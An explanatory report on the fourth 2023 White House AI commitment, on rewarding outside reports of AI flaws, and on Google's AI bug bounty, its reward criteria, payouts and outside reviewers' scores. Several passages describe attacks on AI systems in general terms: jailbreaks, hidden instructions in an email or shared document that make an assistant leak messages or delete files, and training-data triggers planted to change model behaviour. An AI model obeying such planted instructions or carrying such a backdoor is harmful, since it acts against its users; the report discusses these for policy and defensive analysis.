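# Google's AI bug bounty and the 2023 White House commitment on outside vulnerability reports

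## What did the companies promise about outside reports of AI flaws?

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary promises to the Biden administration about how they would develop and release artificial intelligence. They promised, among other things, to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in AI systems. Google later extended its existing rewards for security researchers to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material on request) and presented this as keeping the promise, though whether it did depends a good deal on the promise's wording.

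The White House published the full text in July 2023 as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies made eight commitments: test their models for dangerous failings with the help of outside experts; share information about risks with governments and one another; protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft; reward outsiders who report weaknesses; help people recognise AI-generated sound and images; publish what their systems can and cannot do; study the harms AI may do to society; and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

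Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later examined the records of all sixteen.

The administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules. James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, was skeptical, saying that many technology companies had a history of not living up to voluntary pledges (O'Brien and Miller, 2023, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*).

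### Bug bounties, security flaws and unsafe output

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report flaws in its products. The company publishes rules on which products people may test, which kinds of flaw are in scope (eligible for a reward), and roughly how much it pays for each kind. Someone who finds a flaw sends the company a report explaining how to reproduce it. Engineers repeat the steps, estimate how much damage an attacker could do, and set the payment accordingly. They then repair the flaw, after which the finder can often publish an account of it. Usually only the first person to report a flaw is paid, and out-of-scope reports earn nothing, even if the flaw is serious.

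Many bounties come with a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. This matters because probing a product for weaknesses can breach its terms of use, and sometimes the law.

Companies developed bug bounties for security flaws. For example, a mistake in a chatbot's code might let a stranger get past the company's access controls and open a customer's saved conversations. Anyone can confirm the flaw by repeating the steps, and changing the code usually fixes it.

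Now suppose a user asks the same chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and it produces a workable recipe. The problem is the answer itself, since the user typed the question into their own account without breaking into anything. Deciding whether an answer is dangerous enough to count takes judgement, and the model may refuse the same question the next time. The problem is also harder to fix, because the company can retrain the model or add a filter, but neither guarantees that the model won't produce the recipe in some other way.

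A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should refuse. It fits awkwardly into a bug bounty because the result is unsafe output, but the user has also set out to defeat a protection, as an attacker would. Indirect prompt injection is an easier case for security teams. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, and these make the model act against its user, for instance by forwarding private messages to the attacker. Like a jailbreak, this attack works through the text the model reads, but it involves an intruder, a victim and leaked information.

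### The wording of the fourth commitment

The promise about outside reports is fourth on the list and has a title and two sentences. In the title, the companies commit to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Security engineers use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The drafters also included "issues", which has no such technical meaning, and this suggests that they meant to cover more than security flaws.

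The companies' stated reason for the promise is that AI systems may still have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming", which means testing in which people play the part of an attacker or a malicious user. In the first commitment, which covers red-teaming, the companies list what their testers should look for, including help with biological or chemical weapons, help with hacking, bias, and a model's capacity to copy itself. Most of these are things a model might say or do, and few are security flaws in the ordinary sense. If outsiders are there to catch what the red team missed, they would presumably look for the same things.

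Under the commitment, companies can either set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to encourage the "responsible disclosure of weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors", or "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs".

Responsible disclosure means telling the company privately and giving it time to act before telling anyone else. A company that chooses new rewards can offer them in many forms, from a weekend contest to a bounty that stays open for years. The wording gives only one example of what to report, which is unsafe behaviour. The phrase "such as" means this is not a requirement, but a prize scheme that rejected every report of unsafe behaviour would be hard to reconcile with the wording.

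A company that uses its existing bug bounty gets no such guidance, because the phrase about existing programmes mentions no kind of flaw. Those programmes paid mainly for security flaws. A company could therefore keep its promise, read literally, by adding its chatbot to the list of eligible products, even if it left its rules on eligible flaws unchanged and declined every jailbreak report.

There is a reasonable case for a broader reading of the sentence. The "or" may only let a company use its existing bounty instead of setting up a second one, with the same purpose either way: finding weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour. On the narrower reading, the drafters asked more of companies that had no bounty than of those that had run one for years, which would be odd. The title and the remark about red-teaming also favour the broader reading.

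The promise's place in the document counts against that reading. The fourth commitment comes under the heading "Security", next to the protection of model weights, and not under "Safety" with red-teaming. The administration's plain-language summary also leans towards security. When the White House announced the September signers, it described them as "facilitating third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities in their AI systems", and mentioned neither unsafe behaviour nor rewards. The drafters may well have hoped for bounties that covered unsafe output, but they did not include that condition in the part of the sentence on existing programmes, so it is difficult to hold a company to it.

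### Which models the promise covered

Under a clause at the top of the July document, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document defines that frontier as the models already released at the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Amazon's Titan and Google's PaLM 2.

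Google's chatbot that summer was Bard, which ran on PaLM 2, so the promise, read literally, did not cover it. The same reading excludes ChatGPT and every other product that the public could use on the day of the signing. Such a limit makes sense for the commitment to protect unreleased weights, or for testing before a launch, but it suits a bounty poorly because outsiders can mostly test only what a company has already released.

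The promise may not have been limited to future systems. The words "for systems within scope" appear in the part of the fourth commitment about new bounties and prizes, but the part about existing programmes refers only to "AI systems". A company that extended an existing bounty might therefore have had to cover its current products too. This is weak evidence, since the drafters may have left the phrase out just to avoid repeating themselves. The White House also wrote that the companies were making the commitments "immediately", which fits poorly with a promise that applied to nothing yet on the market. Google did not invoke the scope limit when it extended its bounty.

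The exemption matters mainly for judging what Google owed in the first months. The drafters listed the models they had in mind, so the most natural reading fixes the threshold at its July 2023 level rather than raising it with each new release. Google began replacing PaLM 2 with its Gemini models that December, and the leading models of late 2026 are far above any threshold from 2023.

In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text for the second group of signers, repeated the fourth commitment word for word but changed its scope to include any model that surpasses the signing company's own "current most advanced model". Under the July wording, a company some way behind OpenAI might have released several better models without the commitment covering any of them, because none surpassed GPT-4. The September wording would cover that company's next real advance. If it had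 applied to Google, a new model would have had to surpass only PaLM 2, not GPT-4, to be covered. Bard as it stood that summer would still have been excluded.

The change in wording probably did not apply to Google. In its announcement, the White House introduced the list with the words "these eight leading AI companies commit to", and described the promises of the first seven as something it had secured in July and was now building on. It did not say that the seven had signed again. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" when the eight companies joined, which could suggest a change for all the companies. But unless the first seven agreed to the change separately, the July wording binds Google.

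### What the companies left open

The companies set no deadline for starting a bounty and no minimum reward. They did not promise to answer reports within a given time or to fix the flaws reported. They also did not promise a safe harbour for testers, although testing a chatbot for unsafe behaviour often requires breaking its terms of use. A company that waited three years and then offered a token reward could still argue that it had kept its commitment.

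In the sixth commitment, the companies promise to publish reports on significant new models within scope, including the results of adversarial testing. They promise nothing similar about the reports that outsiders send them. A company need not disclose how many it received, how many it rejected or what it paid, so outsiders would have trouble checking how it handles them. Wang and colleagues observe that the commitments as a whole lack "decidable criteria" for telling whether a company has done enough, and that nobody set up a way to monitor them. On the day of the signing, O'Brien and Miller noted that the companies had not said who would hold them to account.

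### The promise since 2025

The companies said they "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but did not say who would decide when that had happened.

President Biden's executive order on AI, which followed in October 2023, was not obviously a regulation of that sort. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents, says the order applied mainly to the government and not to private companies. In any case, President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, along with other Biden directives, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

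As Wang and colleagues point out, the end of the order did not undo the commitments. A president can revoke an earlier president's order, but the commitments were the companies' own statements of what they would do. However, the officials who had obtained the promises, and who had said they would keep reminding the companies of them, were out of office.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump obtained a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft, which were among the seven companies that made the July 2023 commitments, did not. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,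 describes it as a one-page pact under which the companies police themselves.

The signers agreed to four layers of control, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" is to make its own assessment, and a board committee is to oversee all of this. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) adds that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and that they accept it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

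Neither the passages in the Free Press Journal nor Mascellino's summary mentions bounties, prizes or reports from the public. The outside auditor comes closest, but the company chooses its auditor, whereas anyone can send a report to a bug bounty. The internal team's duty to see problems fixed arguably covers flaws reported by strangers, but it doesn't commit the company to paying people to find new ones.

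The deadlines that the companies agreed with the administration in December 2026 cover audits and oversight but not reports from outsiders. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim for a first board-level review. If Congress made these measures law as they stand, Google could hardly say that regulation had replaced its 2023 promise on outside reports.

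## How did Google present its bug bounty as keeping the promise?

When Google endorsed the commitments in July 2023, it promised "regular progress reports" on its AI work, in *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*. That September, it published *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, a progress report listing what it had done about the eight commitments.

Google gave a single list of four items for both the third commitment, on protecting unreleased model weights, and the fourth. It had launched a general framework for securing AI systems. It was developing open-source tools and internal standards to protect its models. It had extended its bug bounty to AI. It was taking part in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest with $20 million in rewards from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

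Google didn't say which items met which of the two commitments, but only the bounty clearly fits the fourth. The framework and the tools help engineers build secure systems but don't reward outsiders for reports. The contest rewards outsiders for using AI to find and fix flaws in software generally, not for reporting flaws in Google's AI.

Under the first commitment, on red-teaming, Google mentioned a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, where over 2,000 people tested several companies' language models. Alongside the conference, Google hosted a hackathon in which 30 expert bug hunters tested its own AI products. The hackathon might have counted toward the fourth commitment, which allows contests as well as bounties, but a standing bounty is much better evidence of a lasting effort than a single event for 30 people.

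### September or October?

In the September document, Google wrote that it had already "expanded the scope" of its bounty to reward anyone who reported vulnerabilities in its AI systems. But on 26 October, Richardson and Hansen (2023) announced in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, "Today, we're expanding our VRP" (Vulnerability Reward Program, Google's name for its bug bounties). Richardson and Hansen were the Google vice presidents for trust and safety and for security engineering.

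A second post from the same day, *Google's reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products* (Google, 2023), probably explains the difference. In it, Google referred back to the September document, called the extension one of its most important steps on the commitments, and published the details "for the first time". Google may therefore have decided on the extension by September, or even begun accepting AI reports by then, and written up the rules later.

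October matters more to outside researchers, because Google had not published criteria for AI flaws until then. A reward encourages people to look for flaws only if they know which ones qualify. Google did not break its promise by publishing the criteria about three months after the signing, since the companies had set no deadline. But in September it was already reporting as done something that researchers could not yet make much use of.

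Google's descriptions of the promise also varied. Richardson and Hansen wrote that the companies had committed to "advancing the discovery of vulnerabilities in AI systems", leaving out the broader word "issues". The post on reward criteria kept both "issues" and "vulnerabilities". In December, Crisp and Keller (2023) and two Google colleagues published *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* on the security news site Dark Reading. The article called the extension "part of our effort to implement" the commitments. That is a more modest claim than the title of the September document, because it leaves room for further steps.

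### What Google agreed to pay for

Google's October criteria divide most AI flaws into five categories. In a prompt attack, someone writes text that steers a model away from what its makers intended. Training data extraction means getting a model to repeat passages from its training data. In model manipulation, an attacker secretly changes how a model behaves, for instance by adding training data that makes a certain phrase trigger the behaviour the attacker wants. Adversarial perturbation means giving a model an input that reliably produces a badly wrong result, such as a doctored file that a malware scanner accepts as safe. Model theft means extracting a model's design or weights.

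| Category | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Hidden instructions that change a victim's account | Jailbreaking a chatbot in one's own session |
| Training data extraction | Recovering sensitive, non-public material | Recovering public or harmless material |
| Model manipulation | A planted trigger that leads to changes in a victim's account or data | A planted trigger that affects only what the model writes |
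| Adversarial perturbation | Reliably fooling a security control in a way an attacker could exploit | A wrong answer that gives an attacker no realistic way to do harm |
| Model theft | Extracting the exact design or weights of a confidential model | Extracting an approximation, or details of a model that is not confidential |

The out-of-scope case for model manipulation is an inference from Google's statement that tampering counts only when the model's output is used to change a victim's account or data. Google gave no out-of-scope example itself.

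The test in all five categories is whether the flaw could harm a user's account or data, or Google itself. Google describes this in its criteria for adversarial perturbation as a "feasible path to Google or user harm". The finder can expect a reward if instructions hidden in a shared document make an AI assistant delete the reader's files, but not if the same technique only makes it answer in rhyme, because that harms nobody. Model theft qualifies because it harms Google.

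Security teams normally judge reports this way, but the test doesn't obviously cover harm to anyone else. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, the person at risk may never have used a Google product, and Google pays no bounty for the jailbreak that produced the answer.

Google also invited reports that fit none of the five categories if they met its general requirements for a security or abuse flaw. It ruled out flaws it already knew about, copyright complaints, and harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible.

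### Rewards under the Abuse VRP

Google ran its AI bounty as part of the Abuse VRP, which pays people who find ways to misuse a product's features on a large scale. One of Google's examples is a way to post enough fake reviews on Google Maps to change a business's rating without triggering Google's defences.

In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contained the same AI criteria and set rewards of $100 to $13,337. A panel judged how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do. The reward was up to $13,337 if both were rated high and $1,337 if both were rated medium. If both were rated low, the finder got public credit but no money.

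In the same rules, Google described the bounty as "experimental and discretionary" and reserved the right to cancel it at any time. These terms are consistent with a voluntary promise, but they gave researchers no guarantee that the bounty would last.

### The AI VRP of October 2025

On 6 October 2025, Google moved its AI rewards into a separate programme, the AI VRP. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) presented the move as a clarification that would give researchers all the rules on AI flaws in one place. They again directed reports of harmful content to the feedback buttons inside Google's products.

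The new rules sort products into three tiers, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The flagship tier covers the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail. The standard tier includes the coding agent Jules, AI Studio (a tool for developers) and the less central Workspace applications. Most other AI features are in the third tier.

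| Type of attack | Flagship | Standard | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a victim's account or data | $20,000 | $15,000 | Not reported |
| Extracting sensitive data | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

These top rewards exclude bonuses. With a bonus, an outstanding report can earn up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Even without one, the new maximum is 50% higher than the Abuse VRP's $13,337.

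The programme also covers theft of a model's parameters, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, unauthorised use of features that run on Google's servers, and attacks that disable a service for a long time. Google defines most of these by what the attacker achieves, not by the technique. SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections are out of scope, but this can hardly apply to an injection that changes a victim's account, since such changes earn the highest reward. Google has therefore kept its 2023 test, with more detail about what counts as harm and more money for the worst cases.

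### How much Google has paid for AI flaws

In its September document and its October post on criteria, Google said it had paid researchers over $12 million the year before. TechRadar's *Google adds generative AI threats to its bug bounty program* makes clear that this was the 2022 total for all of Google's products. Google's wording was accurate, since it referred to researchers "who tested our products". But the figure predates the AI extension, so it doesn't show how much Google would pay for flaws in AI.

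Two years later, Kotsovinos and Flynn reported that Google had paid "over $430,000" for AI flaws alone. Google paid $10 million in bounties in 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Paid $10m in Bug Bounties to Security Researchers in 2023*. It paid $11.8 million in 2024 and $17.1 million in 2025, according to heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. If Google paid at an even rate within each year, it spent about $27 million between the October 2023 announcement and the launch of the AI VRP, and about 1.6% of that went to AI flaws.

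For comparison, Google (2025), in its review of the 2024 bounties, reported paying $100,115 for one flaw in the Chrome browser. That was almost a quarter of what researchers had earned for reporting AI flaws in two years.

The 1.6% may be too low, however, because it is unclear whether the $430,000 includes rewards from an invitation-only AI hacking event that Google held in Tokyo in April 2025. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, participants filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000. If the $430,000 excludes these rewards, the total was about $830,000, or 3% of what Google paid. If it includes them, everyone else who reported an AI flaw over the two years shared about $30,000. In that case, nearly all the money went to people Google had invited, and the bounty open to the public barely functioned as an incentive.

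The figures for 2025 are higher. Google paid over $890,000 for AI flaws, about 5% of its total bug bounty rewards. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the whole sum to the AI VRP, but that programme opened only in October, so the figure probably includes rewards Google paid earlier in the year under the Abuse VRP. In the same year, Google paid over $3.7 million for flaws in Chrome, $3.5 million for flaws in its cloud services and $327,000 for those in its open-source software.

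These sums may leave out payments for some AI flaws. In 2025 Google added rewards for problems in AI features to its Chrome bounty, and its Android bounty paid for weaknesses in the version of Gemini that runs on phones. The total also depends on how many valid reports arrive, and AI features were still a new part of Google's products, so a small total does not necessarily mean that Google was stingy. Still, the $12 million beside the pledge was a poor guide to the scale of the AI bounty.

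### Changes to Google's bounties in 2026

Google changed several of its bounties in 2026, mostly because AI tools had made reports much easier to produce. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* describes an overhaul of the Chrome and Android programmes. Google cut its standard Chrome rewards, some of them to a tenth according to researchers, and asked for short reports with proof of the bug. For Android, it focused on flaws that are harder for AI to find and raised the top reward to $1.5 million, 50 times the AI VRP's top reward.

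In March, Google's engineers warned of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" to the open-source bounty, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Some reports contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes in places where they did no harm. Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports, and in April it stopped rewarding reports of product flaws in its less important projects, according to Rudra (2026), in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*.

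These measures evidently weren't enough. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities (flaws in the open-source code itself) through that bounty. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. It still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, which affect how software is built and distributed, such as exposed passwords that would let an attacker publish a tampered version of the software. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, adds that reports submitted before October are unaffected.

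The pause does not appear to have affected the AI VRP, which is a separate programme. In its notice, Google encouraged researchers to try its other bounties instead. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, names the AI VRP as the place to report flaws in open-source projects closely linked to Google's AI products. There is no sign that Google changed the AI VRP's rules or rewards in 2026.

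The AI VRP could have the same problem, particularly if people who used to send automated reports to the open-source bounty now send them there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* notes that anyone reporting a flaw must first verify it and show a clear threat within the programme's scope, which gives some protection. But the open-source bounty had also demanded stronger proof for at least some flaws, and Google still closed part of it.

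### The missing reference to the White House

Google mentioned the commitments again in its annual responsibility report for 2023, *AI Principles 2023 progress update*, describing them as part of a "milestone moment" for AI governance. Its more recent accounts of the bounty do not mention them.

In April 2025 the OECD published Google's answers to a questionnaire on the G7 countries' code of conduct for advanced AI. One question was whether the company had "incentive programs for the responsible disclosure of risks, incidents and vulnerabilities", which is close to the subject of the fourth commitment. Google (2025) replied that it had updated its VRP to encourage reports about its AI products, but did not mention that it had promised the White House something similar. Elsewhere in its answers, Google gave examples of voluntary commitments it had signed, naming one on elections and one on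 child safety.

When Kotsovinos and Flynn launched the AI VRP that October, they used the word "commitment" for Google's own aim of using AI to give defenders an advantage over attackers, rather than for the White House pledge. They listed the new bounty as one way of upholding that aim.

Google's February 2026 responsibility report, *Progress Report*, describes the AI VRP in a passage on security research and never mentions the White House commitments. Google now justifies the bounty by saying that outside researchers add "another layer of stress testing" to its own checks. This resembles the companies' original argument for the fourth commitment, that systems may still have weaknesses after red-teaming, but Google no longer presents the bounty as something it promised to do.

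## How did outside reviewers score Google?

One reviewer gave Google full marks for its handling of outside reports about AI flaws, and a team of researchers gave it half marks. The two reviews measured different things, and the half marks depend on a debatable reading of the fourth commitment. A journalist and a policy institute also asked Google what it had done about its commitments, but neither scored it on this one.

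### Could outsiders get a report to Google?

In February 2024 Adam Jones, writing in a personal capacity, scored companies out of 20 on how they received reports of flaws. The companies had made AI safety promises to the American and British governments. Jones read each company's published procedures and sent test reports to see if the procedures worked. Google and the chipmaker Nvidia both got 20. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, had a separate entry for the promises made in Britain and got 18. Microsoft also got 18, Anthropic 13 and OpenAI 12. The average across all 16 entries was about 11.

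These scores mostly reflected basic competence. A company that listed an email address and answered its messages would have earned 17 points, enough for fifth place, but 12 of the 16 entries scored lower. By contrast, Jones could find an email address for every company's press office within minutes.

A perfect score therefore meant mainly that Google had a working reporting channel. This is close to the British government's request for "clear, user-friendly, and publicly described processes" to handle reports about models. The fourth commitment is about rewards, and one commenter on the review wished Jones had tracked which companies offered bug bounties.

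Jones mentioned that Google paid for reports of model vulnerabilities. But Jones counted jailbreaks and bias as model vulnerabilities, and Google's bounty covers only part of what that definition includes.

Expectations have since risen. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from the Stanford research centre CRFM, recommends an interface that lets outsiders report flaws anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduces and fixes them. Many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't allow for this. An arrangement that scored 17 out of 20 in early 2024 would fall well short of that standard.

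Piao, Li and Woods, of the University of Edinburgh, analysed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established policy. Only 18% mentioned AI risks.

### What Google said when asked

On the first anniversary of the commitments, Heikkilä (2024), in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, asked the seven original signers how they had addressed each one. All but Inflection replied, and outside researchers commented on the answers. According to Wang and colleagues, the article found evidence of progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on outside reporting. This last finding is about the group rather than Google in particular.

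The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to the companies in December 2024. It asked Google about the White House commitments and a separate accord on AI in elections, signed in Munich in February 2024. The Brennan Center (2025) later published the replies. Google's later public accounts of its bounty do not mention the White House, but its reply of 17 January 2025 covered all eight commitments in order.

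Under the fourth commitment, Google said it was expanding more of its bounties to get outside help finding vulnerabilities in its AI systems. It said it had also held events for security researchers and encouraged research into generative AI products with a higher risk of abuse, and that it was working towards "consistent, researcher-friendly safe harbor policies". The work on safe harbor went beyond the commitment, although the wording implies that Google's policies were not yet consistent. Google did not say how many AI reports it had received or how much it had paid for them.

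Amazon and Inflection described their efforts in similar terms. Amazon said it encouraged "reputable researchers" to report security vulnerabilities, including in its AI. Inflection said its bounty had at first focused on "traditional systems and platform vulnerabilities" but now explicitly included AI features. None of the three said it rewarded reports of unsafe output. This suggests that these signers saw the promise as mainly about security, though they also had an interest in seeing it that way.

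The Brennan Center had told companies that its report would cover both the White House commitments and the election accord. But *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, published in February 2025, rates them only on the accord, which doesn't cover bounties. Google was one of six companies that responded to all three of the review's requests for information, and it reported progress on several of the accord's commitments. The Brennan Center accepted the companies' own accounts without checking them. Its review therefore provides no independent evidence on the fourth White House commitment, which concerns outside vulnerability reports, although the published replies include Google's answer on it.

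### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues published the most thorough review in October 2025. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. As evidence, they accepted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They started with each company's main documents, then used an AI search service to find more and checked the pages it returned.

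Two of the four authors scored everything independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so many of these judgements must have been close. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

Google satisfied 23 of the 30 indicators, or 76.7%. That put it third, behind OpenAI at 83.3% and Anthropic at 80%, and well above the average of 53.3%. On the fourth commitment it scored only 50%, which was still above the average of 34.4% because eight companies scored zero.

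A zero in this review means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. A company that scores zero may still be meeting some commitments, since it may have good reason not to describe, for example, how it protects its model weights. But Wang and colleagues point out that a company that wants reports from outsiders has every incentive to publicise its rewards. Except for bounties open only by invitation, a lack of public evidence therefore probably means there was no bounty.

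### Two points for an either-or promise

The fourth commitment accounts for two of the 30 indicators. A company gets one point for establishing bounties, contests or prizes, and another for including AI systems in an existing bug bounty. Google got the second point for extending its VRP to generative AI in October 2023. It did not get the first because the reviewers judged that it had expanded an existing bounty rather than established a new one.

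But the commitment joins these with "or", a word that Wang and colleagues leave out when they quote the text behind the second indicator. So a company that chose one of the two routes, as the wording allows, gets half marks.

If either route were enough, the five companies that scored 50% (Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta) would score 100%, as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI already do. The other eight would stay at zero, so the average would be 50%.

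Merging the two indicators leaves 29 in total, of which Google satisfies 23, or 79.3%. Anthropic had earned both points and now gets only one for this commitment, so it also has 23. The two companies now tie for second place behind OpenAI, which has 24.

The paper's title is about whether companies "make good" on their commitments, and by that standard a company shouldn't lose marks for declining an option. The original method still has some merit. It was meant to use small, separate questions that could be answered from documents. Two points may also be fair as a measure of effort, since a company that opens a new bounty as well as extending an old one has arguably done more.

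The reviewers also gave some companies full points for commitments that did not apply to them. Anthropic automatically received all four points for labelling AI-generated sound and images because it produces neither. Palantir received all three points for protecting model weights because, as far as the reviewers knew, it did not develop frontier models. But Inflection lost the point for extending an existing bounty because it "did not have an existing bug bounty". If the reviewers had treated that indicator as inapplicable too, Inflection would have scored 100%.

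### Did Google get the same treatment as its rivals?

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI received both points, so they may have done something that Google had not. To earn the point for establishing a bounty, a company needed a scheme that was open to outsiders, covered its main AI model or system, and rewarded reports of "model vulnerabilities and safety issues". Company-wide bounties did not count, and the company had to publish enough for the public to understand how its scheme worked.

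Anthropic has the strongest case. It got the first point for an invitation-only bounty aimed at safety problems in its models, and the second for expanding that bounty to universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that Google's bounty, by contrast, excludes jailbreaks. Even so, Anthropic's two points come from a single bounty, and the reviewers cite the same announcement for both.

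OpenAI also got one point for launching a bug bounty and another for expanding it to include "model issues", and Wang and colleagues again cite a single 2023 announcement for both.

Microsoft is the closest comparison. It got the first point for launching a new AI bounty and the second because its bounty for Copilot, its AI assistant, follows the terms of its existing programmes. Google could have described its extension in much the same way, since it too had written new criteria for AI flaws and run the rewards under an existing programme. The main difference in the reviewers' explanations is that Microsoft presented its AI bounty as a new programme, while Google said it was expanding an old one.

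The reviewers therefore seem to have held Google to a stricter standard than OpenAI and Microsoft, which got two points for what look like similar arrangements. That doesn't mean Google deserved the missing point, since taking one away from Microsoft would have been as consistent as giving one to Google. The criterion covers safety issues, and Google's rules excluded many of these, but the reviewers did not give this as their reason. They used almost the same words to deny the point to Adobe, and they didn't mention whether Microsoft's bounty covers safety issues when explaining its score.

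Google might also have earned the point through contests, which the commitment allows. Its reply to the Brennan Center mentioned helping to launch the Adversarial Nibbler Challenge, a competition to find blind spots that let image generators produce harmful pictures. The challenge is much closer to "unsafe behaviors" than anything in Google's bounty rules, but Google listed it under the second commitment, on sharing information. It probably would not have changed the score, because the reviewers required a contest to cover the company's main model, which they took to be Gemini 1.0 for Google, and nothing in Google's description indicates that this one did. The August 2023 hackathon for 30 bug hunters took place before Gemini's release.

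The AI VRP opened too late for the review. A new review that treated Google as this one treated Microsoft would probably give it both points, since Google now has a separate programme for AI. That would double its score on the fourth commitment, although jailbreak reports would still earn no reward.

### Why Nvidia got both full marks and zero

The table compares Jones's scores with Wang and colleagues' scores for the fourth commitment, and adds the recalculated figures. Apple signed after Jones's review.

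| Company | Jones (out of 20) | Wang and colleagues | If either route is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 20 | 50% | 100% |
| Nvidia | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Inflection | 16 | 50% | 100% |
| Meta | 14 | 50% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Cohere | 12 | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Salesforce | 9 | 0% | 0% |
| Adobe | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Amazon | 6 | 50% | 100% |
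| IBM | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Palantir | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Scale AI | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Stability AI | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Apple | Not scored | 0% | 0% |

Nvidia's two results are compatible because the reviews measured different things. Jones tested whether reports get through, and singled out Nvidia's contact point for model vulnerabilities as exceptionally clear and easy to use. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies reward reports, and found no evidence that Nvidia had a bounty, contest or prize covering its AI.

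OpenAI and Anthropic had the opposite problem. They offered rewards but got mediocre scores for their reporting channels. Outsiders need both a company that answers their reports and a reward that justifies spending weeks looking for flaws. On the recalculated scores, Google is the only company with full marks in both reviews, but neither review compared how much companies paid.

Rewards matter more for the fourth commitment because the companies promised to "incent" reports, not just accept them. Nvidia's zero is therefore the more relevant of its two results, and Google's 20 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it first appears.

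### Making promises that outsiders can check

Apart from Jones's test reports, all these reviews relied on what companies chose to publish or tell the reviewers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the design of the commitments, which included no monitoring. They found that companies' accounts of their own progress could be unreliable. Salesforce, for example, said it encouraged outside reports through its bug bounty, but did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems.

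The reviewers recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies publish that evidence, for instance in a report six months after signing. They also want companies to separate what they changed because of a commitment from what they would have done anyway. That would be especially useful in assessing Google, which already ran bug bounties and might have extended them to AI without any promise to the White House.

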